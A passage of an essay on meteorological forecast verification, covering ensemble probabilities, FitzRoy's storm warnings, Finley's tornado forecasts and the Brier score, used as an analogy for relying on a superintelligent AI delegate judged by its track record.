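# Forecast verification in meteorology as a model of trust without understanding

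## Weather forecasts, verification and the question of delegation

Few people who take an umbrella because their phone shows a 70% chance of rain could say how that figure was produced, but mostly it serves them well. Since the nineteenth century, weather services have scored their forecasts against the weather that followed, which meteorologists call forecast verification. The scores give people a reason to rely on a forecast without understanding how it was made. If a good record makes it reasonable to rely on a weather model they cannot follow, perhaps people could rely in the same way on an artificial intelligence that made decisions for them.

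### How a forecast becomes a percentage

Modern forecasting relies on numerical weather prediction, in which a computer solves the physical equations of the atmosphere, starting from current observations. These come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and above all satellites. A group of states jointly runs the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). According to Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues in *From space to forecast*, it receives around 800 million observations a day and, after quality control, makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system. Most come from satellite instruments, which detect radiation and other signals. Scientists then have to infer temperature and humidity from these signals.

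Even 60 million observations leave gaps, and measurements contain errors, so ECMWF also uses a recent short-range forecast. As its *Fact sheet* on data assimilation explains, it adjusts this forecast, within the limits that physical laws allow, until it closely matches the latest measurements. The result, which meteorologists call the analysis, is the best available estimate of the present state of the atmosphere and the starting point for the next forecast.

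The model then moves forward in small steps. According to Penn State's *Lesson 13*, part of an introductory meteorology course, the computer calculates what wind, temperature, moisture and other conditions will be a minute or two later at many points on a virtual Earth, then repeats the calculation from those values until it has covered several days. Errors enter throughout because the starting state is imperfect, the computer rounds its numbers and skips the moments between steps, and some processes, such as turbulence near the ground, are so complex that modellers replace them with simplified formulas called parameterizations.

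Because the atmosphere is chaotic, small differences at the start can grow into large ones later. The Penn State course demonstrates this with a simple set of equations for a chaotic system. Two runs whose starting values differ by 0.01% agree for a good while and then diverge completely, while runs that start 1% apart diverge much sooner.

Forecasters respond by running the model many times from slightly different starting states, all consistent with what the instruments recorded. This set of runs is called an ensemble. ECMWF has produced ensemble forecasts since 1992, and its *Fact sheet* on the method gives the present number of runs as 51: one from the best available data and 50 with small changes to the starting state and to the model itself. Forecasters take the share of runs in which an event occurs as its probability. In an example from *Understanding ensemble forecasting*, published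 by the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, six runs out of 24 have more than 5 mm of rain, so the chance of that much rain is 25%. With 51 runs, rain in 36 of them gives a probability of just over 70%.

The Met Office usually corrects that raw count statistically, based on how its earlier probabilities turned out. The person with the umbrella may therefore see a probability that already reflects how past forecasts performed.

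A percentage also has to refer to a defined event. In the United States, the National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability* defines the chance of rain as the probability of at least 0.01 inch of rain, or the equivalent in melted snow, at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period. The same page describes what looks like an older method, in which a forecaster multiplies their confidence that rain will arrive by the fraction of the area they expect it to cover if it does. A forecaster who is 80% sure of showers over half the area and one who is 40% sure of rain over all of it would both publish 40%, although they expect quite different weather.

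### What the user, the forecaster and the developer each understand

"Nobody understands the forecast" would be an exaggeration. Several people understand different parts of it.

People who use a forecast understand almost nothing about how its figure was produced, and they often misread what it means. Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig, in *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change* (2020), asked a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany what "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Only 23% chose the correct answer, that it will rain on 30% of the days with such a forecast, while 47% thought it would rain in 30% of the area. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), asked 750 people in five cities a similar question. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers gave the meteorologists' answer, but no majority did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan or Athens, where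 the most common reading was that it would rain for 30% of the time.

Misreading the number did not change behaviour much, though. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella on an hour's errand. Those who read the forecast correctly said 56% on average, those who thought it referred to time said 54%, and those who thought it referred to area said 51%. A forecast of 70% exceeds all three averages. The Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts*, reporting a review of 25 years of research, goes further and concludes that people can understand probability forecasts and make better decisions with them. Someone can use a probability sensibly without knowing what an ensemble is.

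A forecaster's understanding is largely knowledge of how the models tend to err. Meteorologists learn which model does better with which type of weather, and how far ahead each is useful. The Penn State course gives the example of Hurricane Florence in September 2018. About a week before landfall, an ECMWF ensemble showed more than 50 possible tracks, spread widely near the American coast. No forecaster could tell from these where the storm would make landfall, but one who knew the models' biases and what steers hurricanes could say that damage somewhere along the Carolina coast was likely, which was enough for people to start preparing.

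Not every forecast draws on this expertise. According to the Met Office's *How accurate are our public forecasts?*, many app and website forecasts, including its own, come straight from a combination of models with no meteorologist involved. The Met Office says this works very well in most situations but can struggle in extreme ones, such as the heat of July 2022, when parts of Britain passed 40°C. Experts can also share users' confusions. Fleischhut and colleagues tested 144 specialists at the German weather service, and only 77% chose the right meaning of "30% chance of rain".

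The model's developer knows the equations, the simplifications and the reasons for both. What the developer cannot do is follow the calculation. An upgrade by ECMWF brought the points of its ensemble grid from 18 to 9 kilometres apart, on 137 levels of the atmosphere. Over the whole surface of the Earth that works out at roughly six million columns of air and more than 800 million points, for each of 51 runs, at every time step. A developer who suspects a mistake can stop the program and examine any one of those values, and can say what rule should have produced it. Nobody could read them all in a lifetime. (Machine-learning weather models, which learn from past weather data without being given the equations and which ECMWF now runs beside its physical model, take away some of this knowledge of the rules as well.)

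### Checking steps and checking outcomes

Philosophers call a system opaque when the person relying on it cannot follow or check the steps to its result. Paul Humphreys, who brought the idea into the philosophy of computer simulation, called simulations opaque in 2004 because most of their steps are "not open to direct inspection and verification". *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), which quotes the passage, adds that a system may be opaque to some of its users and not to others, which fits weather forecasts well. The paper also allows that people may establish trust in a method without understanding how it works. Another paper, *Grounds for trust* (2019), reads Humphreys as tracing opacity to human limits, and asks whether opacity can coexist with some form of knowledge.

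In Humphreys' phrase, "verification" means checking the steps. Meteorologists use the word for the systematic comparison of forecasts with what was then observed, without checking the steps that produced them, and it has that meaning from here on. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body under the World Meteorological Organization, compares a forecast to an experiment, which no one would consider complete until the outcome was known.

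A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability forecast was good. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain may have been sound even if the day stays dry, since it allowed for three dry days in ten. Verification therefore requires many forecasts. Rain should follow about 70 out of 100 forecasts of 70%, and meteorologists call forecasts that pass this test reliable or well calibrated. Other measures, such as the Brier score, summarize the gap between probabilities and outcomes in a single number.

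Verification also measures skill, which is accuracy beyond that of a simple reference forecast such as climatology, the long-run average for the place and season. Accuracy alone is not enough because some forecasts are easy. The working group's example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which anyone could make and which will nearly always be right.

A track record is the whole set of a forecaster's or system's past outputs, including the failures, each matched with its outcome. The Met Office reports from its own record that its four-day forecast is now as accurate as its one-day forecast was 30 years ago. A user can understand this, and to some extent act on it, without knowing what data assimilation is.

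Whether such a user *trusts* the forecast or merely relies on it depends on what trust involves. *That's not what my app says* (2024), a survey of American weather app users by Vaughn, Sherman-Morris and colleagues, adopts a definition of trust in information as a kind of "reliance upon information received from another person". It also reports a common division of trust into competence, integrity and benevolence, and notes that benevolence may matter more when the source is human. It helps to distinguish trust from reliance, which is acting on the expectation that something will perform, as people do when they cross a bridge. Trust adds that someone can demand an explanation from the trusted party, such as the bridge's engineer, and that there are consequences if the explanation is poor.

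In June 1944, according to the Penn State course, American and British meteorologists using different methods disagreed about the weather for the Allied landings in Normandy. Group Captain James Stagg, the chief meteorological adviser, first brought General Eisenhower their agreed advice to postpone the attack planned for 5 June. He then brought a forecast that the weather on the 6th would be just good enough, though one of the British teams still had doubts. Eisenhower could not redo the analysis, but he could question Stagg in person, and the decision to sail remained his own.

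### From forecaster to delegate

A superintelligent delegate is an AI system far more capable than people that has authority to decide on their behalf. It would make the forecast, as Stagg did, and also the decision, as Eisenhower did. Suppose that a region puts such a system in charge of its water supply, and one March it empties a reservoir that engineers have always kept full until summer. When residents ask why, they are asking for assessable reasons, which are reasons that the people affected by a decision can check for themselves.

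People might get the delegate's reasons. Checking a plan is often easier than finding it, and a very capable system might point to a crack in the dam that any engineer could inspect. But the reasons could be impossible to follow in at least two cases. The decision might depend on too many readings and interactions for anyone to work through, as in a weather model but on a larger scale. Or it might depend on concepts that no person has, in which case there would be no equivalent of the equations that meteorology students learn, and no expert would understand even the rules. The delegate could still offer an explanation in plain words, but people might find it persuasive without being able to tell whether it was accurate or had much to do with the decision.

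Here the weather forecast looks like a helpful precedent. The argument from it runs:

1. People rely on weather forecasts that they do not understand.
2. Verified outcomes justify that reliance.
3. People could verify the outcomes of a superintelligent delegate's decisions in the same way.
4. Therefore verified outcomes could justify reliance on the delegate, even without assessable reasons.

Premise 1 is the least controversial if "people" means the users. The surveys support it, and the remaining disagreement is about how much it matters that forecasters and developers understand more than users do.

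The same dispute applies to premise 2. A critic can say that the record justifies only part of our confidence in forecasts, and that the rest comes from known physics and from professionals who notice when a model goes wrong. On this view, a system that nobody could inspect would deserve less confidence even if its record were equally good. Another doubt is whether users respond to the record at all. Vaughn and colleagues found a strong correlation, 0.77, between how accurate people thought their weather app was and how much they trusted it, but they did not measure how accurate the apps were. This doubt concerns why people rely on forecasts, while premise 2 concerns whether they are right to. A defender can accept that most users have never seen a verification score and still hold that the scores make their reliance reasonable.

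The sharpest dispute is over premise 3. A rain gauge will show by tomorrow night whether it rained, and the forecast will not have affected the rain. But the decision to empty the reservoir changes what happens next, and nobody can observe the summer that would have followed if the water had been kept. People may also disagree about whether the actual summer was a good one. Defenders of the premise can reply that many decisions have measurable results, and that people could ask a delegate to forecast those results in advance and then score the forecasts.

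Someone could also accept all three premises and still resist the conclusion in practice. The premises concern performance, and a person may hold that whoever has authority over others owes them reasons, however good the results. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella does not raise this problem, because anyone who doubts the 70% forecast can leave it at home.

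## Deciding what counts as a correct forecast

The argument from weather forecasts depends on verified outcomes. Anyone can verify a forecast of one shower over one street by looking out of the window, but verifying several hundred forecasts is harder. Someone has to decide which event each forecast was about, who will observe whether it happened, and how often a person with no forecasting ability would have been right anyway. Changing any of these decisions can change the rating of the same forecasts from poor to excellent. Meteorologists learned this in two public disputes in the nineteenth century, one over British storm warnings and the other over American tornado forecasts.

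### FitzRoy's storm warnings

Robert FitzRoy, who had captained the *Beagle* on Charles Darwin's voyage, headed the Meteorological Department of the Board of Trade, a British ministry whose duties included merchant shipping. *The history of the British Meteorological Office to 1905* (Burton, 1989) dates his first storm warnings to 6 February 1861. Clerks at coastal telegraph stations sent weather readings to London. When FitzRoy expected a gale, he telegraphed the places in its likely path, and people there hoisted a cone or drum that looked the same to ships from every side. That August he began issuing daily weather forecasts, which newspapers printed. These forecasts seem to have gone beyond his instructions.

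FitzRoy kept a register of his warnings and collected coastal readings, newspaper extracts and reports from ports to compare with it. Burton has a low opinion of this system. From July 1861 another branch of the ministry, the Wreck Department, ran its own check by having observers, mostly coastguards, note the weather for 72 hours after each warning. FitzRoy resented this check and complained in *Forecasts of Weather*, a defence of his methods for a lifeboat journal, that it had made his office slower to issue warnings, for fear that someone would compile a record of useless ones.

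He died in 1865, and the government suspended the warnings at the end of 1866. The following year Colonel W. H. Sykes, MP for Aberdeen, tried to get them back by reading their record to the House of Commons. Hansard, the report of parliamentary debates, gives his figures:

| Year | Warnings | Right about a storm | Right about wind direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1862–63 | 160 | 81% | no figure given |
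| 1863–64 | 125 | 68% | 52% |
| 1864–65 | 129 | 75% | 33.6% |
| All three years | 414 | 75% | 38% |

Three warnings in four were counted as correct, which sounds far better than the record Parliament had heard of while FitzRoy was alive. In July 1864, according to Hansard, one member called the predictions "twice wrong for once right". But Stephen Cave, who answered Sykes for the government, pointed out that the definition of success was generous, since a warning counted as right if a gale followed "within two or three days".

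The 38% figure for direction is hard to interpret. FitzRoy's cones distinguished only between the northerly and southerly halves of the compass. If the figure is a share of all warnings, then roughly half of the warnings that were followed by a gale had the direction right, which is about what guessing would achieve. FitzRoy had a partial answer, which was that the Wreck Department's observers did not seem to know that the signals meant only two directions. If the same misunderstanding affected the figures that Sykes read out, some of the warnings counted as wrong had the direction right.

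### Counting by station or by sea area

A bigger disagreement was over what to count as one warning. Burton explains it with a stretch of the north-east coast of England where the Wreck Department had observers at nine places, including Whitby, Hartlepool and Berwick. When FitzRoy warned that coast, the department recorded nine warnings. If Whitby then had a gale while the wind at the other eight places stayed just below gale force, the department marked one warning right and eight wrong, a score of 11%. Modern British practice would treat the whole stretch as a single sea area, Tyne, so the gale at Whitby would make the single warning correct, a score of 100%.

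Burton recounted some of the old returns by both methods:

| Period | By station | By sea area |
|---|---|---|
| Three days in 1863 | 84 of 193 right (44%) | 28 of 37 right (76%) |
| December 1863 | 236 of 387 right (61%) | 68 of 76 right (90%) |

Burton deliberately included a notable failure among the three days, so they are not a fair average. The December figures cover the whole month. The worst warning that month went to 72 stations on 26 December, and 14 of them (19%) had a gale. Counted by sea area, the same warning was right in 9 of 14 cases (64%).

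A still looser standard counts each signal as one forecast for all the coast it covered. By that standard, all eight warnings that December were right, since a gale followed at 14 stations or more each time. FitzRoy's department used a similar standard when it counted the warnings that gales or heavy squalls had followed "somewhere around the coast". Across the three standards, the score rises from 61% to 90% to 100%, while the forecasts and the weather stay the same.

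Both sides had a reasonable case. FitzRoy held that his methods could give a fair probability for a district but could not allow for local peculiarities, so a count by station penalised him for a precision he had never claimed. The official committee reviewing his work replied that if he warned a whole district of a gale, it ought to reach most places there. A skipper in Berwick who stayed in harbour for three calm days would probably have agreed with the committee. Anyone judging an AI system in charge of a region's water would similarly have to decide whether one dry village counts as a failure. The people who keep the score should choose the unit beforehand, and it should match what they have led users to expect.

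The observers were also poorly placed to judge warnings meant for ships at sea, where the wind is usually stronger. They stood on land, often in sheltered places, and estimated the wind without instruments. FitzRoy complained that landsmen were judging him. The committee answered that most of them were seafaring men in the Coastguard, which was true but did not address their sheltered positions. Some years later the Board of Trade used the same observers to check a new series of storm messages, then abandoned the check because their positions did not represent the open sea. Burton notes that nobody seems to have revised the verdict on FitzRoy afterwards. The 72-hour window probably helped FitzRoy, by letting some warnings count as correct because of a gale other than the one forecast.

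By the late 1870s the official scores also counted a warning as a success if the wind reached force 6 on the Beaufort scale, although a gale starts at force 8. According to Burton's tables, gales followed 55.3% of warnings in 1885, and including strong winds raised the claimed success rate to 79.3%. In 1902 gales followed 55.5% of warnings, and the claimed rate was 87.5%. Someone who saw only the claimed rates would have concluded that the warnings had improved by eight points, when the share followed by gales had hardly changed.

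### Useful, popular and "mainly empirical"

After FitzRoy's death, the Board of Trade asked a committee of three, chaired by the scientist Francis Galton, to examine his department. In a report that went before Parliament in April 1866, the committee harshly criticized almost everything, including his statistics, publications and daily forecasts. It relied on the Wreck Department's station counts. It still found the storm warnings "to a certain degree successful" and recommended ending only the daily forecasts and continuing the warnings while someone worked out and tested the principles behind them.

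The Galton report described storm prediction as "too full of promise of practical utility to be allowed to die", in a passage that Cave read aloud in 1867 and Hansard preserves. Some summaries, including a history page published by the Met Office, wrongly say that the report called for all forecasting to cease. The mistake is understandable, because the report added that if the government could not afford the whole programme, it should postpone forecasting, since a warning service had to be based on better observations.

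The refusal came from the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific academy. The government wanted it to supervise the department's scientific work, as the Galton report had suggested. Malcolm Walker quotes the Society's reply of October 1866 in the Royal Meteorological Society's *History Group Newsletter* (2015). The Society's Council would help with observations but would not take on the warnings, which were "founded on rules mainly empirical", meaning rules drawn from experience rather than established laws. Ministers could arrange for warnings elsewhere if they wanted them. The Board of Trade made no such arrangement and suspended the service from 7 December 1866. The Society's Meteorological Committee, which critics then and since have blamed for the suspension, did not exist until 1 January 1867, although it then refused for months to restart the warnings.

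Two groups of scientists looked at the same service and reached opposite conclusions. Galton's committee disliked the method but gave some weight to the results, while the Council thought that the lack of a method settled the matter. The experts who investigated FitzRoy's forecasting questioned his deputy, Thomas Babington, and concluded that nobody could state the procedure as rules or laws, or pass it on as instructions. Thomas Milner Gibson, who had been the minister responsible, told the Commons that FitzRoy had made many successful prophecies but that no one had established whether they rested on a system that others could use.

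This is a serious worry about any track record, because a record is evidence only about whoever or whatever produced it. If the skill was FitzRoy's own, his results couldn't show how well his office would forecast without him. But the evidence here is more favourable to the warnings than Milner Gibson was. According to Burton, Babington was doing most of the forecasting by late 1864. The score for 1864–65 was 75%, the same as the average for all three years, so FitzRoy had apparently taught some of what he knew.

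Seafarers did not share the Council's objections to the warnings. Sykes reported 28 petitions to the House for the warnings' return, with 1,744 signatures, and called the objections scientific pedantry. The best reply came from Joseph Baxendell, a secretary of the Manchester Literary and Philosophical Society. According to Burton, he pointed out that people already relied on rules whose theory was incomplete, such as those for the strength of metals and for correcting compasses in iron ships. He argued that a predictive science advances by comparing its predictions with what happened. He was defending reliance on a record without a full explanation, while the record itself was in dispute.

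After a large deputation visited the Board of Trade in May 1867, the Meteorological Committee learned that it would lose its government grant unless it took on storm warnings. It still tried to avoid making predictions. In June, according to Hansard, it was declining to send warnings but collecting information from which it hoped to frame rules. In July it was willing to telegraph to Aberdeen that a gale was blowing at Penzance, but not to say whether Aberdeen should expect one. The service resumed on that basis on 30 November 1867, according to Walker, who dates the first signals to 10 January 1868. A sailor who saw the drum had to walk to the telegraph office, read where the storm was and judge for himself whether it would reach him. Full warnings in FitzRoy's sense resumed only in 1874.

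The half-measure also left it unclear what would count as an error. In 1871 Sykes asked how many warnings had gone out and how many had come true. According to Hansard, the minister replied that the Committee could supply much of the information, though not in the form Sykes had requested, and that it did not regard the warnings as prophecies or the storms that followed as fulfilments. People could still count how often a storm followed a message, as the Board of Trade's observers had done for a time. But a message reporting a gale at Penzance was not a forecast of one at Aberdeen, so a calm day at Aberdeen did not prove it wrong.

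Deaths at sea are also hard to use as a test of the warnings. Burton prints official figures of 896 lives lost on and near the British coast in 1866, 1,333 in 1867 and 824 in 1868. The peak came in the year when Britain had practically no warning service. Burton is rightly cautious about the small sample, since 1867 was also the year in which the most people got into danger, as one would expect if the weather was worse. The share of those in danger who died was also the highest of the decade, at nearly 19%. That may be a little more telling, but nobody can say how many would have died that year if the warnings had continued.

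### Finley's tornado forecasts

FitzRoy's critics and defenders argued mostly about the event and the observer. The problem of the baseline became apparent in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) treats the argument that followed as the real start of the study of forecast verification.

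Between March and May 1884, Finley made forecasts, usually twice a day, for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Each forecast covered eight hours, or sometimes sixteen. He said only whether conditions were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, but he scored these statements as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado". A tornado forecast was right if a funnel cloud appeared clearly inside the district during the forecast period. Finley had more than 800 reporting stations and admitted that they were too few for so large a territory, so some of his false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

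Murphy arranges the results in what statisticians now call a contingency table, which sets each possible forecast against each possible outcome:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of forecasts that were correct. Over the whole period, 2,708 of 2,803 were correct (28 forecasts of a tornado and 2,680 of no tornado), or 96.6%. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

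By Finley's chosen measure, then, he did worse than someone who knew only that tornadoes are rare. His forecasts still seem useful, because they identified 28 of the 51 occasions when tornadoes occurred, while always forecasting "no tornado" would have identified none. The measure is misleading because it counts each of the 2,680 easy, correct forecasts of no tornado as much as each of the 28 difficult, correct forecasts of a tornado.

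### What Gilbert and Peirce rewarded

Gilbert's remedy was to leave out the easy answers. He first took the occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed, which number 100 + 51 − 28 = 123, and asked what share of them were hits. The answer is 28/123, or 0.228. He then allowed for luck. Finley forecast tornadoes on 100 occasions out of 2,803, and tornadoes occurred on 51. If he had scattered his 100 forecasts at random, he could have expected 100 × 51 / 2,803 hits, which is about 1.8. Gilbert subtracted these lucky hits from the top and bottom of the fraction:

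(28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = 0.216

A perfect forecaster scores 1 on this measure and a random one scores 0. A forecaster scores well by predicting tornadoes without raising many false alarms, and a false alarm lowers the score about as much as a miss.

The philosopher and logician Charles Peirce published a different answer that November. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some fraction of the forecasts and that someone guessing at random had made the rest. The score is the fraction that would have to come from the infallible forecaster to produce the observed table. This turns out to be simple to calculate. One takes the share of tornado occasions for which Finley forecast a tornado, and subtracts the share of quiet occasions for which he also forecast one:

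28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

A forecaster scores well on Peirce's measure by distinguishing occasions with tornadoes from those without. Because there were so many occasions without tornadoes, false alarms hardly affect the score. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, notes that the score moves towards the hit rate when the event is rare. In Finley's table, 54 extra false alarms would cancel the gain from turning one miss into a hit.

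The same change in forecasting can therefore raise a forecaster's score on one measure and lower it on the other. Suppose that Finley had issued 200 more tornado forecasts, and that 10 of them had correctly predicted tornadoes that he missed. He would have had 38 hits, 262 false alarms and 13 misses. His score on Peirce's measure would have risen from 0.52 to 0.65, while his score on Gilbert's would have fallen from 0.22 to 0.11.

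Arithmetic can't determine which forecaster is better, because the answer depends on how much harm a missed tornado does compared with a false alarm. Someone with a storm cellar nearby can tolerate many false alarms. In Murphy's account, a writer named Nichols argued in 1890 that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might be too low to justify an ordinary rain forecast. The army was less tolerant of false alarms. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, General William Hazen stopped tornado forecasting in 1887 because he believed the predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes. The country's first official tornado forecast came in 1948.

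The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen doubted that any single number could measure the quality of forecasts. He preferred to check whether different weather followed different forecasts, and Murphy reproduces his example from Hamburg in the summer of 1883. After month-ahead forecasts of warm weather, the weather was warm 17% of the time and cold 50% of the time. After month-ahead forecasts of cold weather, the figures were 14% and 54%, so the forecast made almost no difference to what people should expect. With daily forecasts, warm weather followed 77% of the "warm" ones and none of the "cold" ones. A table of these percentages is enough to show that the daily forecasts were more informative, though a single score is handier for comparing forecasters over many years.

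### Skill is relative to a reference

Meteorologists now put the lesson of the Finley affair into a general form, the skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the reference forecast)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1. One that matches the reference has a skill of 0, and one that does worse has negative skill. The error can be the number of wrong forecasts, the average miss in degrees or, for probabilities, a measure such as the Brier score.

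How good a forecast looks then depends on the reference it is compared with. Besides climatology, Murphy lists chance and persistence. Chance means forecasts that have no connection with the weather, as in Gilbert's correction, and persistence means forecasting that the current weather will continue.

Finley's table shows how much the choice of reference can matter. He was wrong 95 times. A forecaster who issued the same number of tornado forecasts at random would have been wrong about 147 times, so Finley's skill against chance is 1 − 95/147, or about 0.35. A yes-or-no forecast based on climatology would be "no tornado" every time and would be wrong 51 times, so his skill against climatology is 1 − 95/51, or about −0.86.

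Persistence is often the harder reference to beat over short periods, because tomorrow tends to resemble today. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service's forecasts of tomorrow's temperature miss by 2°C on average, the seasonal average misses by 4°C, and repeating today's temperature misses by 2.5°C. The service could correctly report a skill of 0.5 against climatology or 0.2 against persistence. A reader who saw only the first figure might not realise that repeating today's temperature does nearly as well as the forecasts.

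Climatology can also mean different things depending on which years it comes from. H. H. Clayton, another participant in the Finley affair, wrote in 1889 that forecasts become valuable only when they do better than a statement of well-known facts about the local climate. He wanted those facts to come from earlier years. Gilbert had used the number of tornadoes in the same three months he was scoring, which no one could have known in advance. Murphy sides with Clayton, because forecasters get no credit for predicting an unusual season if the reference already contains that season's actual frequency.

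### What the 75% leaves out

Unlike Finley's table, Sykes's figures for FitzRoy's warnings give only the top row of a contingency table. About 311 warnings were followed by a gale (hits) and 103 were not (false alarms). The bottom row is missing because Sykes did not say how many gales arrived without a warning, or how many periods passed with neither a warning nor a gale. The Wreck Department's check could not have supplied these numbers, since its observers kept watch only after a warning had gone out.

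Without that row we can't calculate the base rate, which is how often a gale would have come within three days whatever FitzRoy did. Suppose that a gale struck some part of the warned coast on 37 days in every 100, and that each day was independent of the last. Then 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or 25%, of three-day periods would have no gale and 75% would have at least one, so a clerk who chose warning dates at random would have matched FitzRoy's 75%. If gales came on only 10 days in 100, the clerk would have been right 27% of the time, and 75% would be an impressive result. Real gales tend to come in spells, which lowers the clerk's score somewhat. The right gale frequency to use would be the one for the seasons in which FitzRoy issued most of his warnings.

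So FitzRoy's 75% doesn't show on its own whether his forecasts had skill, though the sailors who petitioned may well have noticed something real. Only 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts came true, but that does show some skill, because tornadoes occurred on just 1.8% of the occasions he forecast for. A tornado was about 15 times as likely as usual when he predicted one.

A known base rate can still mislead if it mixes places that differ. Imagine two harbours, each with 100 three-day periods. Gales strike the exposed one in 60 of them and the sheltered one in 10. A forecaster who knows this and nothing else about the weather issues warnings at random, for 80% of the periods at the exposed harbour and 10% at the sheltered one:

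| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct negatives | Peirce's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed harbour | 48 | 32 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Sheltered harbour | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 0 |
| Both together | 49 | 41 | 21 | 89 | 0.38 |

At each harbour the warnings are pure guesswork, and the score is zero. Combining the two sets of results raises the score to 0.38. On Gilbert's measure the combined score is 0.22, slightly better than Finley's. All the apparent skill comes from knowing that one harbour is stormier than the other, which the sailors at both already knew. Comparing each forecast with the base rate for its own place and season before combining the results avoids this error.

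Some of Finley's critics came close to this. M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, thought the basic mistake was averaging the success rates of different kinds of prediction. Another critic, Hazen (not General Hazen), objected that the scoring did not distinguish districts where tornadoes were common from those where they were rare.

The objection can be partly tested, because Murphy reprints Finley's counts by month and by length of forecast. Peirce's measure is 0.41 for March, 0.77 for April, 0.57 for the eight-hour forecasts in May and 0.26 for the sixteen-hour ones. Each figure rests on only 10 to 14 tornado occasions, so the differences between them may not mean much. But all four are well above zero, and mixing the months cannot account for Finley's 0.523. All these figures still combine the 18 districts, and a forecaster who knew only which districts were prone to tornadoes would have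 earned part of the score.

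## Scoring probabilities: the Brier score and the reliability diagram

Finley forecast "tornado" or "no tornado", so any one of his forecasts could turn out wrong. By contrast, a 40% chance of rain allows for both a wet day and a dry one. *Some Proposals for Modifying the Probability of Precipitation Program* (1986), by the US National Weather Service meteorologists Sangster and Manker, describes such a forecast as "both right and wrong" whether or not it rains. A single day can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, which are the only two probabilities that a yes-or-no forecast uses, according to *Probabilistic Forecasting*, a primer from NSSL, an American storms laboratory.

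A thousand forecasts of 40% are much easier to fault. If they are sound and the days are independent, rain should follow about 400 of them, and 99 times in 100 the count will fall between 360 and 440. If it rained after 500 of them, the odds against that happening by luck would be more than a billion to one. A critic could then say with confidence that the forecaster's 40% was too low, though not which particular forecasts were wrong. Five wet days after ten such forecasts would not support the same complaint, because a sound forecaster would see exactly five about a fifth of the time.

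### Brier's score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, as the National Weather Service was then called, proposed a way to score a whole set of such forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, coded each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and took the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. In its modern form, the Brier score is the average of these squares:

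Brier score = (1/N) × sum of (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, o is the outcome and N is the number of forecasts. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 0% or 100% that turns out wrong scores 1, the maximum. Lower scores are better, and because errors are squared, doubling an error quadruples its score.

Brier's own formula gives exactly twice the modern score for rain. He wanted it to work for any number of categories, so he added up the squared errors for all of them:

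P = (1/n) × sum over categories j and occasions i of (f_ij − E_ij)²

E_ij is 1 if occasion i fell in category j and 0 otherwise. With two categories, a forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance also gives "no rain" 30%, and the two errors are the same size. Brier's score counts both errors and runs from 0 to 2, while the modern score counts only one and runs from 0 to 1.

Brier illustrated his score with ten actual forecasts, too few to establish anyone's ability. It rained after three of them, and the forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another would have done best by saying 30% every time, which would have scored 0.42. But nobody knows beforehand that three days in ten will be wet. If climatology had suggested 20%, repeating that figure would have scored 0.44. The modern scale halves these scores to 0.095, 0.21 and 0.22. The small difference between the last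 two is the improvement a forecaster would gain by foreseeing that the whole period would be wetter than usual, without knowing which days would be wet.

Brier also argued that forecasters could not improve their expected score by stating a probability they did not believe. Statisticians now call a score with this property proper. When members of the Weather Bureau tried the score on six-hour rain forecasts, some criticized it at first. Brier attributed most of the criticism to misunderstanding, or to their disillusionment at finding how seldom they could forecast rain with much confidence.

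The formula does not depend on how the forecaster arrived at f. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) treats it as obvious that it makes no difference whether a person or a machine produced the probabilities, and notes that meteorologists were scoring human experts this way long before computers could produce probabilities. Verifiers can therefore score an opaque system in the same way.

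The formula also leaves out how much rain fell. Sangster and Manker complained that the American scoring treated a hundredth of an inch the same as six inches, so a 10% forecast got the same penalty for either amount. They proposed adding up the rain that fell after forecasts of each probability. In their trial, on 62 days in the cool season of 1985–86, just over half of the rain in the first forecast period came after forecasts of 90%, and only 0.28 inches out of nearly 90 came after forecasts of 0%.

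### Splitting the score into three

Two forecasters can both have a Brier score of 0.155 even if one knows more about the weather, because the score also depends on how well they express what they know as probabilities. In 1973 Allan Murphy published a way to measure the two separately.

The derivation starts with all the forecasts that gave the same probability f. Let o now stand for the share of them that rain followed. Each wet day costs (1 − f)² and each dry day costs f², so the average cost in the group is

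o(1 − f)² + (1 − o)f² = (f − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first part on the right is the penalty for stating the wrong number, and it is zero if rain followed 40% of the 40% forecasts. The second part would remain even then, because the forecaster gave the same probability to days that turned out wet and days that turned out dry.

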